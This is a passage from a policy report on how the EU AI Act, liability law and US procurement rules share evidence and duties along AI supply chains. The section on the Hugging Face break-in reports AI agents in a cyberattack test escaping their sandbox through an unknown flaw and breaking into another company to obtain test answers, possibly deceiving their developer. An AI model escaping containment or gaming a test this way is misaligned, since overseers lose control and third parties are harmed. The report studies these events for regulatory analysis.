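Article 25(4) barely addresses suppliers further up the chain, and Schnurr concedes that what they pass on depends on their own contracts. Schnurr would also limit the legal duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and let suppliers rule out high-risk use in their terms, unless they knew about that use and had accepted it. This would spare small suppliers from requests about systems they know nothing of, but the vendor would have no right to learn about the model in the filter unless the filter's owner had negotiated for that information. Apple, Booking.com and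 Microsoft were among the companies that supported the series in which the paper appeared, though it includes a disclaimer that the views are the author's own.

Schnurr reads suppliers' duty to disclose as covering only information that the provider needs for a specific obligation, but would allow broader questions about parts that affect the system's risks more. If the ranking tool failed, the vendor could reasonably ask which threshold a rented component had used, but probably not ask for the component's source code.

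Suppliers have to send some information unprompted, because the vendor won't ask the host about a new model version it doesn't know exists. Schnurr therefore wants agreements to cover both notices that suppliers send on their own initiative and answers to the provider's questions.

Agents are harder to fit into this scheme. When a ranking tool looks something up on a website while it runs, no written agreement covers the lookup, and the website's owner may not know that the tool exists. Schnurr leaves open whether services used in this way count as suppliers.

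The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms. In June, Schnurr was still asking for official guidance on how far up the chain the duties reach and which requests a supplier may refuse.

### When a change makes a firm the provider

The agency starts out as a deployer, with fairly light duties. Under Article 25(1) it can become the provider of a high-risk system in three ways:

- **It puts its own name on the system.** This would happen if the agency relaunched the vendor's ranking tool under the city's brand, although a contract can leave the provider's obligations with the vendor.
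- **It makes a substantial modification.** In the Act, this is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.
- **It changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk.** If agency staff began using the assistant's answers to decide who gets the rent supplement, the assistant would become a high-risk system and the agency its provider.

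The vendor would then stop being the provider of that system, but would have to help the new provider. Since the July amendments, the Act has specified that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. This is the Act's clearest description of what one company must show another, and it would give the agency much of what it lacks.

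The vendor can avoid all of these obligations by stating clearly in advance that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. An agency that did so anyway would take on all of a provider's duties without a right to the documents it needed to fulfil those duties.

It is unclear how big a change has to be to count as substantial. A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* (2025) calls this as much a technical question as a legal one. It also describes firms that build on other companies' models as the "squeezed middle", because customers may demand assurances that these firms can't obtain from the model's developer.

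The Commission's guidelines from July 2025 set a separate test for changes to the model. The Commission treats a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. If the developer used 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the vendor would have to use more than 3 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning on a few thousand benefits letters would take far less, and rewriting the system prompt involves no training. The vendor could therefore greatly change what the model tells residents without becoming its provider.

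### Between the vendor and the agency

Article 13 requires the vendor to give the agency instructions for use. The instructions for the ranking tool would have to cover its purpose and accuracy, when it may fail, how staff should oversee it and, where relevant, how to collect and read its logs. The vendor doesn't have to name the host or the maker of the model in them. It must describe its use of other companies' models and tools in its technical documentation, but that documentation is for regulators. The instructions might therefore not extend the agency's accountability horizon.

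Article 26, in turn, requires the agency to monitor the tool. If staff have reason to think it poses a risk, they must stop using it and inform the vendor and the national authority. They must immediately report any serious incident, first to the vendor.

Both companies must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only those under their control. Schnurr points out that a provider usually has no access to the logs of a component it reaches over the internet. The host's and the filter company's records are therefore covered only if the agreements under Article 25(4) include them.

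Under Article 86, anyone seriously affected by a high-risk system's output can also ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision. A resident applying for rent help would ask the agency, which knows less about the tool than any of the other parties.

### Reports after serious incidents

Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the national authority once it has found a causal link between the incident and its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider normally has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for the most widespread cases. It can't delay the report until it knows which component was at fault.

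DLA Piper (2025) summarises what counts as a serious incident: a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, a breach of rights would have to be significant and on a large scale. Its examples include discriminatory recruitment software and credit scoring that excludes people from certain areas. A ranking tool that put everyone from one district at the bottom of the list might therefore qualify, but one resident's lost rent money wouldn't.

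The provider must then investigate. The Act requires it to cooperate with the authorities but, as Schnurr notes, does not require the same of its suppliers. If the vendor needs the host's records for the investigation, it again has to rely on what the two agreed under Article 25(4).

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to track and document relevant information throughout a model's life, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

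### What an injured person can obtain

The revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) differs by giving rights to the injured person. EU countries must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including software used over the internet, and counts intangible parts of a product as components. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that the directive also takes account of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale.

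The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the resident who lost a month's rent money couldn't use it.

A different failure of the same kind would qualify. A resident whose boiler has broken asks the assistant about heating costs. The model drafts two sentences: "You can claim for gas canisters for a portable heater. Never run the heater in a closed room, because the fumes can kill." The output filter classifies the second sentence as medical advice and deletes it. The resident runs the heater in her bedroom and is hospitalised with carbon monoxide poisoning.

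She could sue the vendor as the assistant's manufacturer. She could also sue the makers of defective components, who might include the filter's owner and the developer. The host might be liable too, if the assistant can't work without its service. The agency would normally be outside the directive because it only uses the assistant, but it could count as a manufacturer if it had presented the assistant as its own product.

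She first needs evidence. If she can make her claim plausible, perhaps with the saved reply and her hospital records, the court must order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence they hold. The order has to be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. But the directive's disclosure rule applies only to defendants, so if she sues the vendor alone, she may get the draft that contained the warning but not the filter company's records of why it removed the warning. She therefore has a reason to sue every company in the chain that she can identify.

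She still has to prove that the product was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If a defendant doesn't disclose what the court ordered, the court presumes a defect. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If the product was defective and the injury is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.
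- If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because the technology is so complex, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

Defendants can try to rebut each presumption. For the last one, an expert might put her question to the assistant 100 times. If the warning were missing from 70 replies, a defect would look likely even if nobody could explain how it arose.

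In her claim against the vendor, she doesn't have to identify the faulty component, because the whole assistant is the product. Companies that are liable for the same damage each owe her the full amount. The vendor could then try to recover some of it from the filter's owner, and for that the two companies would need to know which component was at fault. The filter's owner could defend itself by showing that the vendor's design caused the defect, for example if the vendor had set the filter to block everything that resembled medical advice.

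Her claim has one serious weakness. The directive's preamble excludes information as such from the definition of a product, so a reader can't use the directive to sue over a mistake in an e-book. The vendor could argue that she relied on bad information, and she would reply that its software malfunctioned by deleting a warning. Courts haven't settled which view applies to chatbots.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have done more for the resident who lost her rent money. The Commission put it forward in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It concerned fault-based claims and could have helped with financial losses where national law allows people to recover them. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. For now, fault-based claims depend on each country's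 rules of evidence. In the interview with Jahangir, Uuk says that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Kim van Sparrentak, have pointed to gaps in the law after this year's incidents with AI agents.

### Hiring in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's information duties. The consequences are clearest in hiring, because several jurisdictions regulate it and employers usually buy their screening software.

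*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews research and regulation on hiring tools. Federal anti-discrimination law is based on the assumption that the employer controls the whole hiring process. In practice, one company's program may extract facts from applicants' CVs, a second company's may rank the applicants, and the employer may set the cut-off. The employer has the legal duty, but the vendors hold most of the evidence and often supply only a summary.

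Each part can also look fair while the whole does not. Regulators use the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb that treats a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as a sign of possible discrimination. Suppose three vendors each supply one stage of a selection process, and women pass each stage at 90% of the rate for men. Each stage meets the standard, but women get through all three at only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of men's rate, which is below the threshold. Each vendor could still give an honest and favourable report on its own stage.

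New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to have their automated hiring tools audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. It places no obligations on vendors, which can decline to take part by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software counts as an automated hiring tool. A review of 116 audits also found missing demographic data and unclear methods.

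Colorado's 2024 law tried to divide the work between developers and deployers. It required developers to supply documentation for deployers' impact assessments, and companies to report discriminatory outcomes to the state's attorney general within 90 days. Sharma and Molamohammadi criticise the law for not defining what information the assessments need, and give June 2026 as its starting date. Lawmakers had already postponed it once and have debated replacing it, so it shows how a state might divide these duties but may not reflect what a Colorado employer must do today.

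California's civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years. Under these rules, a company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf can count as the employer's agent. From January 2027, the state's privacy rules require businesses that use automated tools for significant decisions to notify people beforehand and explain on request how the tool was used. The privacy rules also require some suppliers to give their business customers the facts they need for a risk assessment. This supplier duty is closer to Article 25(4) than anything in New York, but the privacy rules cover only businesses, so they don't apply to a city's benefits office.

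When a vendor is a defendant in a lawsuit, it has to produce evidence itself, so job applicants no longer depend on what employers obtained from it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him by race, age and disability at the many companies that used it. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed him to pursue the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 it let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants across the country. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

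Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that even if all the companies cooperated, none of them could see enough to audit the whole system. Their study didn't include such an audit, so it can't establish this. Companies that combined their logs and tested the complete pipeline could calculate the 73% in the example above, but the laws described here don't require this.

### Laws for frontier developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply instead to companies that train the most powerful models. California's law covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish their safety frameworks and report certain incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).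 The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027.

The laws don't apply to the agency or to the city's vendor, which only rents access to a model. They also don't require a developer to tell its customers about an incident. The vendor can read what the developer publishes, as any member of the public can.

| US rule | Who has the duties | What suppliers must give customers |
|---|---|---|
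| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers | Nothing |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Developers and deployers | Documentation for impact assessments |
| California's privacy rules | Businesses that use the tools, and some suppliers | Facts for the customer's risk assessment |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Nothing beyond what they publish |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

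An incident in July 2026 tested the reporting rules in the United States and Europe. On 16 July the model-sharing site Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that the attack had come from agents running on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes what happened.

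OpenAI was testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the safety filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to a *sandbox*, an isolated environment without internet access. The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. Hugging Face could see the intrusion in its own systems, but OpenAI held the records of what the models had been told to do.

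The three state laws define a reportable incident identically, in four categories. Three of these require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It has two further conditions:

- The deception must not happen in a test designed to elicit it.
- It must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

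Arnold and Llerena find each condition open to dispute. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may have just used every available means to solve the task. The test was meant to provoke cyberattacks, but not on a real company. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the damage was limited and the law defines a catastrophe as mass casualties or more than a billion dollars in damage. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. They also object that people often can't tell whether these conditions apply until someone has reported the details.

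Disclosure duties in the EU are also disputed. The AI Act exempts research and testing on models that aren't yet on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a closed test. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this incident but that future ones may fall outside the Act. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident in any case.

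OpenAI filed no formal report about another incident, called "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming this, and adds that the Act doesn't make clear how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. The AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with the company.

Regulators can also ask for information without waiting for a report. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of model use. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

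Even if the state laws had applied, a report would have revealed little about the cause. Arnold and Llerena note that these laws require little more than a date and a short summary. To separate the model's conduct from the test's weaknesses, an investigator would need to know how secure the sandbox was, what the prompts rewarded, and how the models' safeguards differed from those on public versions. OpenAI and the evaluation group METR have since published more about the incident.

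On 16 November California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including this one, so a court may now obtain further evidence. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that the company knowingly tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety.

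## Public agencies as buyers and holders of evidence

A government can also get evidence by asking for it before buying. When the city's benefits office chose its assistant, it could have required the vendor, in the contract, to keep drafts, log what the filter deletes and report changes to the model. The vendor would then have to do all of this even if no law required it.

The office also needs the evidence more than most companies do. If a shop's chatbot misleads a customer, the shop can refund her without finding out why. An agency that cuts someone's benefits usually has to give her its reasons, and she can appeal. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients notice and a hearing before it stops their payments. If a supplier's software shaped the decision, the agency may need that supplier's records to find out why the decision was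 made.

Residents and journalists can also request an agency's records under freedom-of-information laws. These laws generally cover records that the agency holds or that others hold on its behalf. Whether the public can see the vendor's logs may therefore depend on who owns them under the contract.

But agencies often have no contract with the company whose records they need. Governments buy much of their software through resellers or through a *prime contractor*, the company that signs the contract and hires the others. If the city had bought its assistant from a reseller, there would be four contracts between it and the developer: city and reseller, reseller and vendor, vendor and host, and host and developer. The city could enforce only the first. A duty to keep logs reaches the developer only if each company writes it into its contract with the next, which procurement lawyers call *flowdown*.

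### Michigan's fraud accusations

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a computer system that could find claimants guilty of fraud without staff reviewing the case. Employers reported earnings by quarter, and the system spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose a man earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other eight. Spread over 13 weeks, his earnings come to $500 a week, so he seems to have hidden $500 for every week he was on benefits.

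The system then sent him a questionnaire and gave him ten days to answer. If he did not answer in time, perhaps because he no longer checked his online account, the system could record a finding of fraud. The penalty could be four times the benefits in question, plus interest.

The two rules did most of their damage in combination, because a false suspicion does little harm if someone checks it, and a strict rule about unanswered questionnaires does less harm if most of the suspicions are sound.

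In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants sued agency officials and three contractors. According to their complaint, FAST Enterprises designed and maintained MiDAS, SAS supplied fraud-detection software and CSG Government Solutions oversaw the project. In January 2019 a federal appeals court let the claimants pursue their claim that officials had denied them a fair process. At that stage a court assumes the complaint is true, so the ruling doesn't establish who chose the averaging rule or the ten-day limit. Both operated inside the contractors' software. But only the agency had the legal authority to find someone guilty of fraud, so the agency was responsible for deciding whether a person had to check first.

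The best evidence of how badly MiDAS worked came late, from the agency itself. By August 2017 the agency had reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the system's first two years. It found that 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The gap doesn't measure how much the staff helped, because they may have handled different kinds of case. But their involvement was clearly a poor safeguard, since 44% of those findings were still wrong.

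Calculating these rates required checking each claimant's case, and the agency had the files, so no contractor could have calculated them by testing its own software. In 2022, nine years after the system started, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a separate lawsuit by claimants.

### New York City's chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service. In March 2024 Colin Lecher of The Markup, a news site, reported that the chatbot was telling people to break the law, for example by saying that employers could take a share of workers' tips and that landlords didn't have to accept housing vouchers.

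The chatbot had answered the voucher question correctly at least once. But when ten of the site's staff asked it, all ten got the wrong answer. If the replies were independent, that implies an error rate of at least 74% (at the 95% confidence level).

A test like this can't show which part failed. The city's web pages might not have covered the rule, the search might have missed the right page, or the model might not have used it. The city controlled its pages, and Microsoft ran the model. Microsoft said it was working with city staff to base the answers on the city's official documents, which suggests that the search failed but doesn't prove it.

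The city left the chatbot online and told users to check its answers. Such a warning leaves the checking to people who asked because they didn't know the rule. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said the city would shut the chatbot down.

Since 2022, the city has required its agencies to report each year which algorithmic tools they use and any outside vendor involved. The list helps residents find out whom to ask, but it doesn't record who wrote a prompt or what a search retrieved. The journalists' test needed no supplier's help, so city staff who knew the housing rules could have run it before the launch.

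### What US federal agencies must ask for

Two memos from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tell federal agencies how to buy AI. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, is mostly about competition. It tells agencies to consider whether they can move their data to another system, so that they don't become dependent on one vendor. It also calls for contracts that require vendors to notify agencies before adding new AI features to a product they already use.

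OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, requires agencies buying a language model to obtain, at a minimum, its acceptable-use policy, a model or system card, guidance for users and a way for them to report bad outputs. For some purchases, an agency can also ask how the developer trained and evaluated the model, and what other companies have changed. The last item would be the most useful to a buyer that, like the city, gets the model inside another firm's product.

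Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their procurement policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* records that the memo expires in December 2027. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts little scrutiny. Both memos instruct agencies, so a vendor has to do only what the agency writes into the contract.

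The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing agreements for the whole federal government, has gone further and written the actual contract language. It published drafts in March and June 2026, and the final clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that the clause is formally a deviation from GSA's own regulations. It counts as policy until GSA withdraws it or goes through formal rulemaking, and contracting officers can add it to existing contracts.

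The clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and processes government data, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The duties below come from that alert, Will, and Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026).

| What the contractor must provide | Limit on the duty |
|---|---|
| A summary of the steps in a run, including which model the system chose, which sources it retrieved and which people had access | Only steps that the system performs and records |
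| Notice of a change that makes outputs less truthful or weakens safeguards, within seven days | The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change |
| Access to a replacement model before the old one goes: 30 days for a major version, 15 for a minor one | Reasonable efforts |
| Notice that an outside supplier is retiring a model, within five business days of hearing about it | The supplier still sets the date |
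| Tools for the government to run its own tests on the live system | Best efforts |
| Notice within 72 hours that someone has broken the clause | Material violations only |

If the city's contract contained this clause, the agency could find out whether the search had retrieved the passage about the ten-day deadline. But it might not learn that the filter had deleted the sentence, because the summary doesn't have to include the filter's edits if the vendor's software keeps no record of them. If a required capability doesn't exist when the government awards the contract, the clause lets the contractor develop it on a best-effort basis and use something else in the meantime. Zava therefore advises buyers to request one summary during the pilot and see what is missing. The clause also states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

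The right to test is stronger, because it applies to the system as the contractor has configured it for government users. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would let the government use its own benchmarks at any time and keep them secret, so an agency wouldn't depend on its supplier's choice of questions.

Each company that passes on a retirement notice leaves its customer less time to respond. Zava gives the example of one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire that version on 30 November, 61 days later. If an integrator took five business days to pass this on, its customer would have about 54 days left. If three companies in a row each took that long, the last customer would have about 40 days, and a proper test of the replacement could take 30 of them. Zava also notes that OpenAI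 scheduled its Evals service, a tool for testing models, to shut down on 30 November, so a buyer can lose its testing method at the same time as the model.

The clause covers only federal purchases, so the city would have to copy the wording into its own contract. Zava recommends that private buyers do this but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power.

### Whether the duties reach the developer

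GSA twice changed how far up the supply chain the clause should reach. The March draft made the prime contractor responsible for every company that provided, operated or licensed the AI system, including companies that had no contract with the government. The June draft set separate duties for developers, operators, integrators and service providers. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the June draft also applied its rule against partisan judgments to system prompts and document searches, which integrators often set up.

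Contractors objected that they couldn't make this work. BSA, a software industry group, wrote that they can't "flow up" requirements to the companies that develop models. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called flowdown unworkable for developers who publish their models for anyone to download. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that most contractors only integrate or use models and can't force a developer to reveal a model's intermediate steps. These groups speak for companies that would have borne the cost of complying. But *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) makes a similar point: some suppliers may not know they are supporting a federal contract, which would put the government beyond their accountability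 horizon.

The final clause drops the four roles. Wiley explains that the prime contractor must pass the duties on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate a model, but that a company counts as a subcontractor only if it handles government data. Nvidia's head of external affairs, Bruce Andrews, had asked for roughly this. Will quotes his comment that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

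That principle makes sense for protecting data, but less sense for tracing behaviour. The city's host and the owner of the rented filter both receive residents' questions, so a clause like this would bind them. It would also bind the model's developer if the developer runs the model on its own computers, but not if the host runs a downloaded copy, because the developer then never receives the questions. The developer would be exempt in that case even if its training had caused the fault. Two agencies could therefore have the same fault from the same training, and only one could use its contract to seek the developer's evidence.

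Prime contractors can show that they comply by passing the duties on to subcontractors, collecting signed statements from them and documenting how they were vetted. But a signed statement that the filter's owner follows the rules doesn't help anyone find a sentence the filter deleted.

### Rules that destroy evidence

Some of the clause's protections for government data could make a later investigation harder. When a contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete the data, including what Zava quotes as "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", unless the government directs otherwise in writing. If the city changed vendors in July and the resident appealed in August, the search index would be gone, and nobody could check whether the search could have found the passage about the deadline. An agency with appeals pending should therefore direct the contractor in writing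 to keep the data, or obtain a copy before the contract ends.

The June draft also called for "eyes off" handling, which keeps a supplier's staff from reading government data. According to Letson and colleagues, the audit logs had to track processing without capturing the data. Such a log wouldn't include the sentence that the filter deleted. The draft kept a requirement, which Pullin and colleagues mention, to preserve logs for 90 days after a security incident. A wrong answer about rent money isn't a security incident, so that requirement wouldn't have protected the resident's logs.

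### Model clauses in the EU and public records in the UK

Public buyers in the European Union can choose to use a set of model contract clauses, which a group supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version turns many of the AI Act's requirements into promises to the buyer, including those for technical documentation, instructions and logs.

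It also requires the supplier to help the buyer explain individual decisions, including which factors led to a result and what change in the input would have led to a different one. An agency answering an appeal needs the second kind of explanation, called counterfactual evidence. But the supplier can provide it only if it can rerun the system. Its own suppliers haven't signed the agency's contract, so it would have to obtain the same promises from them.

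The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with people directly. Each record includes the tool's owner, the outside companies that supplied it, its role in decisions, the data it uses and the risks the department sees. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that only 33 records were public by January 2025.

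| Rule | Who must provide the evidence | Does it bind suppliers further up? |
|---|---|---|
| OMB's two memos | The vendor, when an agency asks | Only through the vendor's own contracts |
| GSA's clause | The prime contractor | Yes, if they handle government data |
| EU model clauses | The supplier that signs the contract | Only through that supplier's own contracts |
| UK transparency records | The department | No |

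A British record describes the tool in general, so it wouldn't explain what happened to one resident. It is still useful because a department has to ask its supplier some of these questions before it can fill in the form.

### Inheriting a supplier's safeguards

Governments already have a method for dividing up computer security among several organisations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of safeguards, which it calls *controls* (a narrower use of the word than elsewhere in this report). An agency that rents space on a cloud company's servers *inherits* some controls from the company, such as guards on the door. The agency relies on the company's guards instead of posting its own, and relies on someone else to inspect them.

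FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services, uses a matrix to show who is responsible for each safeguard. For example, the cloud company locks the building, and the agency decides which of its staff get accounts. They share responsibility for two-step login, because the company supplies the feature and the agency has to turn it on.

For the city's assistant, a matrix that also covered the system's behaviour might look like this.

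| Safeguard | Who is responsible | Can the agency inherit it? |
|---|---|---|
| The named model version is the one running | Host | Yes, if the host can prove it |
| The log keeps every sentence that the filter deletes | Filter's owner and vendor | Yes, after a check that it works |
| The documents contain the current rules | Agency | No |
| Replies about new jobs mention the ten-day deadline | Everyone except the resident | No |

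Inheritance works when a safeguard does the same job for every customer, as a lock on a server room does regardless of what is stored inside. But whether a reply keeps the deadline depends on how several organisations' parts work together, so the last row has to stay shared.

The matrix would still be useful for finding gaps. In Michigan, it would have needed a row for checking a fraud finding before the penalty, and somebody would have had to enter a name or leave the row visibly empty. GSA's clause is a small step in this direction. Wiley reports that it requires the contractor to provide guidance and documentation when compliance depends on how the agency configures the model. For example, the vendor could warn the city's agency that a 120-word limit may cut out conditions.

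### Usage limits in the defence supply chain

Usage limits pass in the opposite direction from these duties. A developer decides what customers may not do with its model and relies on hosts and integrators to pass those limits on to the end user.

From November 2024, the data company Palantir offered Anthropic's Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies on Palantir's own platform, which ran on Amazon's cloud. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded permission to use AI models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic kept its limits, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts. The Defense Department also declared the company a supply-chain risk, which put pressure on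 contractors that used Claude. Anthropic challenged that decision in court.

Under GSA's March draft, which appeared shortly afterwards, the effect on such a limit would have depended on where it was set. The draft gave the government a licence to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" and overrode any supplier's terms that conflicted with this. It also barred the system from refusing a request because of a supplier's "discretionary policies", but it didn't require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights, the internal numbers that training sets. A limit in the reseller's terms would have lost its force, and an integrator might have had to remove a filter that enforced one, but a refusal that the developer had trained into the model could have stayed.

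An official whose request was refused couldn't tell from the screen whether the refusal came from the filter or the model. The contract would have treated the two cases differently, so someone would have had to find the source, for example by sending the same request with the filter turned off.

The June draft narrowed the licence to the purposes of the particular contract. Law firms disagree about whether it kept the ban on refusals. Letson and colleagues say it did, while Pullin and colleagues say it didn't. The final clause still takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, according to Wiley, so a developer can't assume that a limit will apply to the government just because a reseller's contract includes it.

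A developer may also be unable to tell whether users respect its limits. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the US military had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic wouldn't say whether its model was involved. The report doesn't show that anyone broke Anthropic's limits. But when a model runs on a classified network under another company's contract, its developer depends on the customer or the contractor to tell it how people use the model.

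### What the agency knows and its suppliers don't

The vendor can see every reply its assistant gives but not what happens to the residents afterwards, which the agency can see. Suppose 400 residents ask about reporting a new job, and the vendor finds that 40 of the replies left out the deadline. The agency's payment records show which residents then reported the job late.

| | Reported on time | Reported late |
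|---|---|---|
| Reply mentioned the deadline | 342 | 18 |
| Reply left it out | 30 | 10 |

The table, which neither organisation could produce alone, shows that 5% of residents who read about the deadline were late, compared with 25% of those who didn't. If the two groups were otherwise alike, omitting the deadline caused about eight of the ten late reports in the second group. But the groups may have differed, because residents who get their answers in Spanish would be more likely to have the deadline cut by the word limit, and might have had other difficulties with the form.

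Complaints arrive sooner than such statistics but undercount the problem, because a resident who never learns of the deadline may not know that the assistant misled her. A supplier can learn more from *overrides*, the cases in which staff reject a system's recommendation, if staff record their reasons. A low override rate can mean either that the system is usually right or that nobody checks it. Even when staff are involved, errors can get through, as happened with thousands of findings in Michigan.

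Federal agencies already have to collect some of this evidence. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) requires them to test high-impact systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and offer people a way to appeal. GSA's March draft would have made contractors supply the information that agencies need for these impact assessments. It would have allowed, but not required, the government to share its test results with a contractor to help it fix problems.

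The same draft let suppliers use feedback containing government data to carry out the contract, but not to improve their products for others. If the city had agreed to such a term, the filter's owner could have used a report of the deleted sentence to repair the city's filter. Using that sentence to retrain the filter for other customers could have broken the contract, even though other benefits offices might have had the same problem. An agency can avoid this by inventing an example that contains no resident's details and giving the supplier express permission to use it.

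Such an example can also become a permanent test. In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (2026) notes that vendors may change their models after a purchase and so undermine what they promised. Mushkani proposes turning people's complaints into tests that run again on every new version, and recording which change each complaint led to. The city's first test would be the resident's question about her part-time job, with a check that the reply mentions ten days. Mushkani based the design on documents about four urban projects and has not yet evaluated it in use.

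Governments also test models before anyone can buy them. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration was withholding information about how the framework works. If the testers found that a model ignores instructions in some circumstances, a city that relied on that model might never find out.

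There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A developer could train its model on published test questions, and detailed results about cyberattacks could help attackers. But the government could publish which versions it had tested, and for which kinds of risk, without revealing the questions or the detailed results. A vendor could then at least see whether the government had tested the version its host was running.

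## What each party should have to share, and how secrets can be protected

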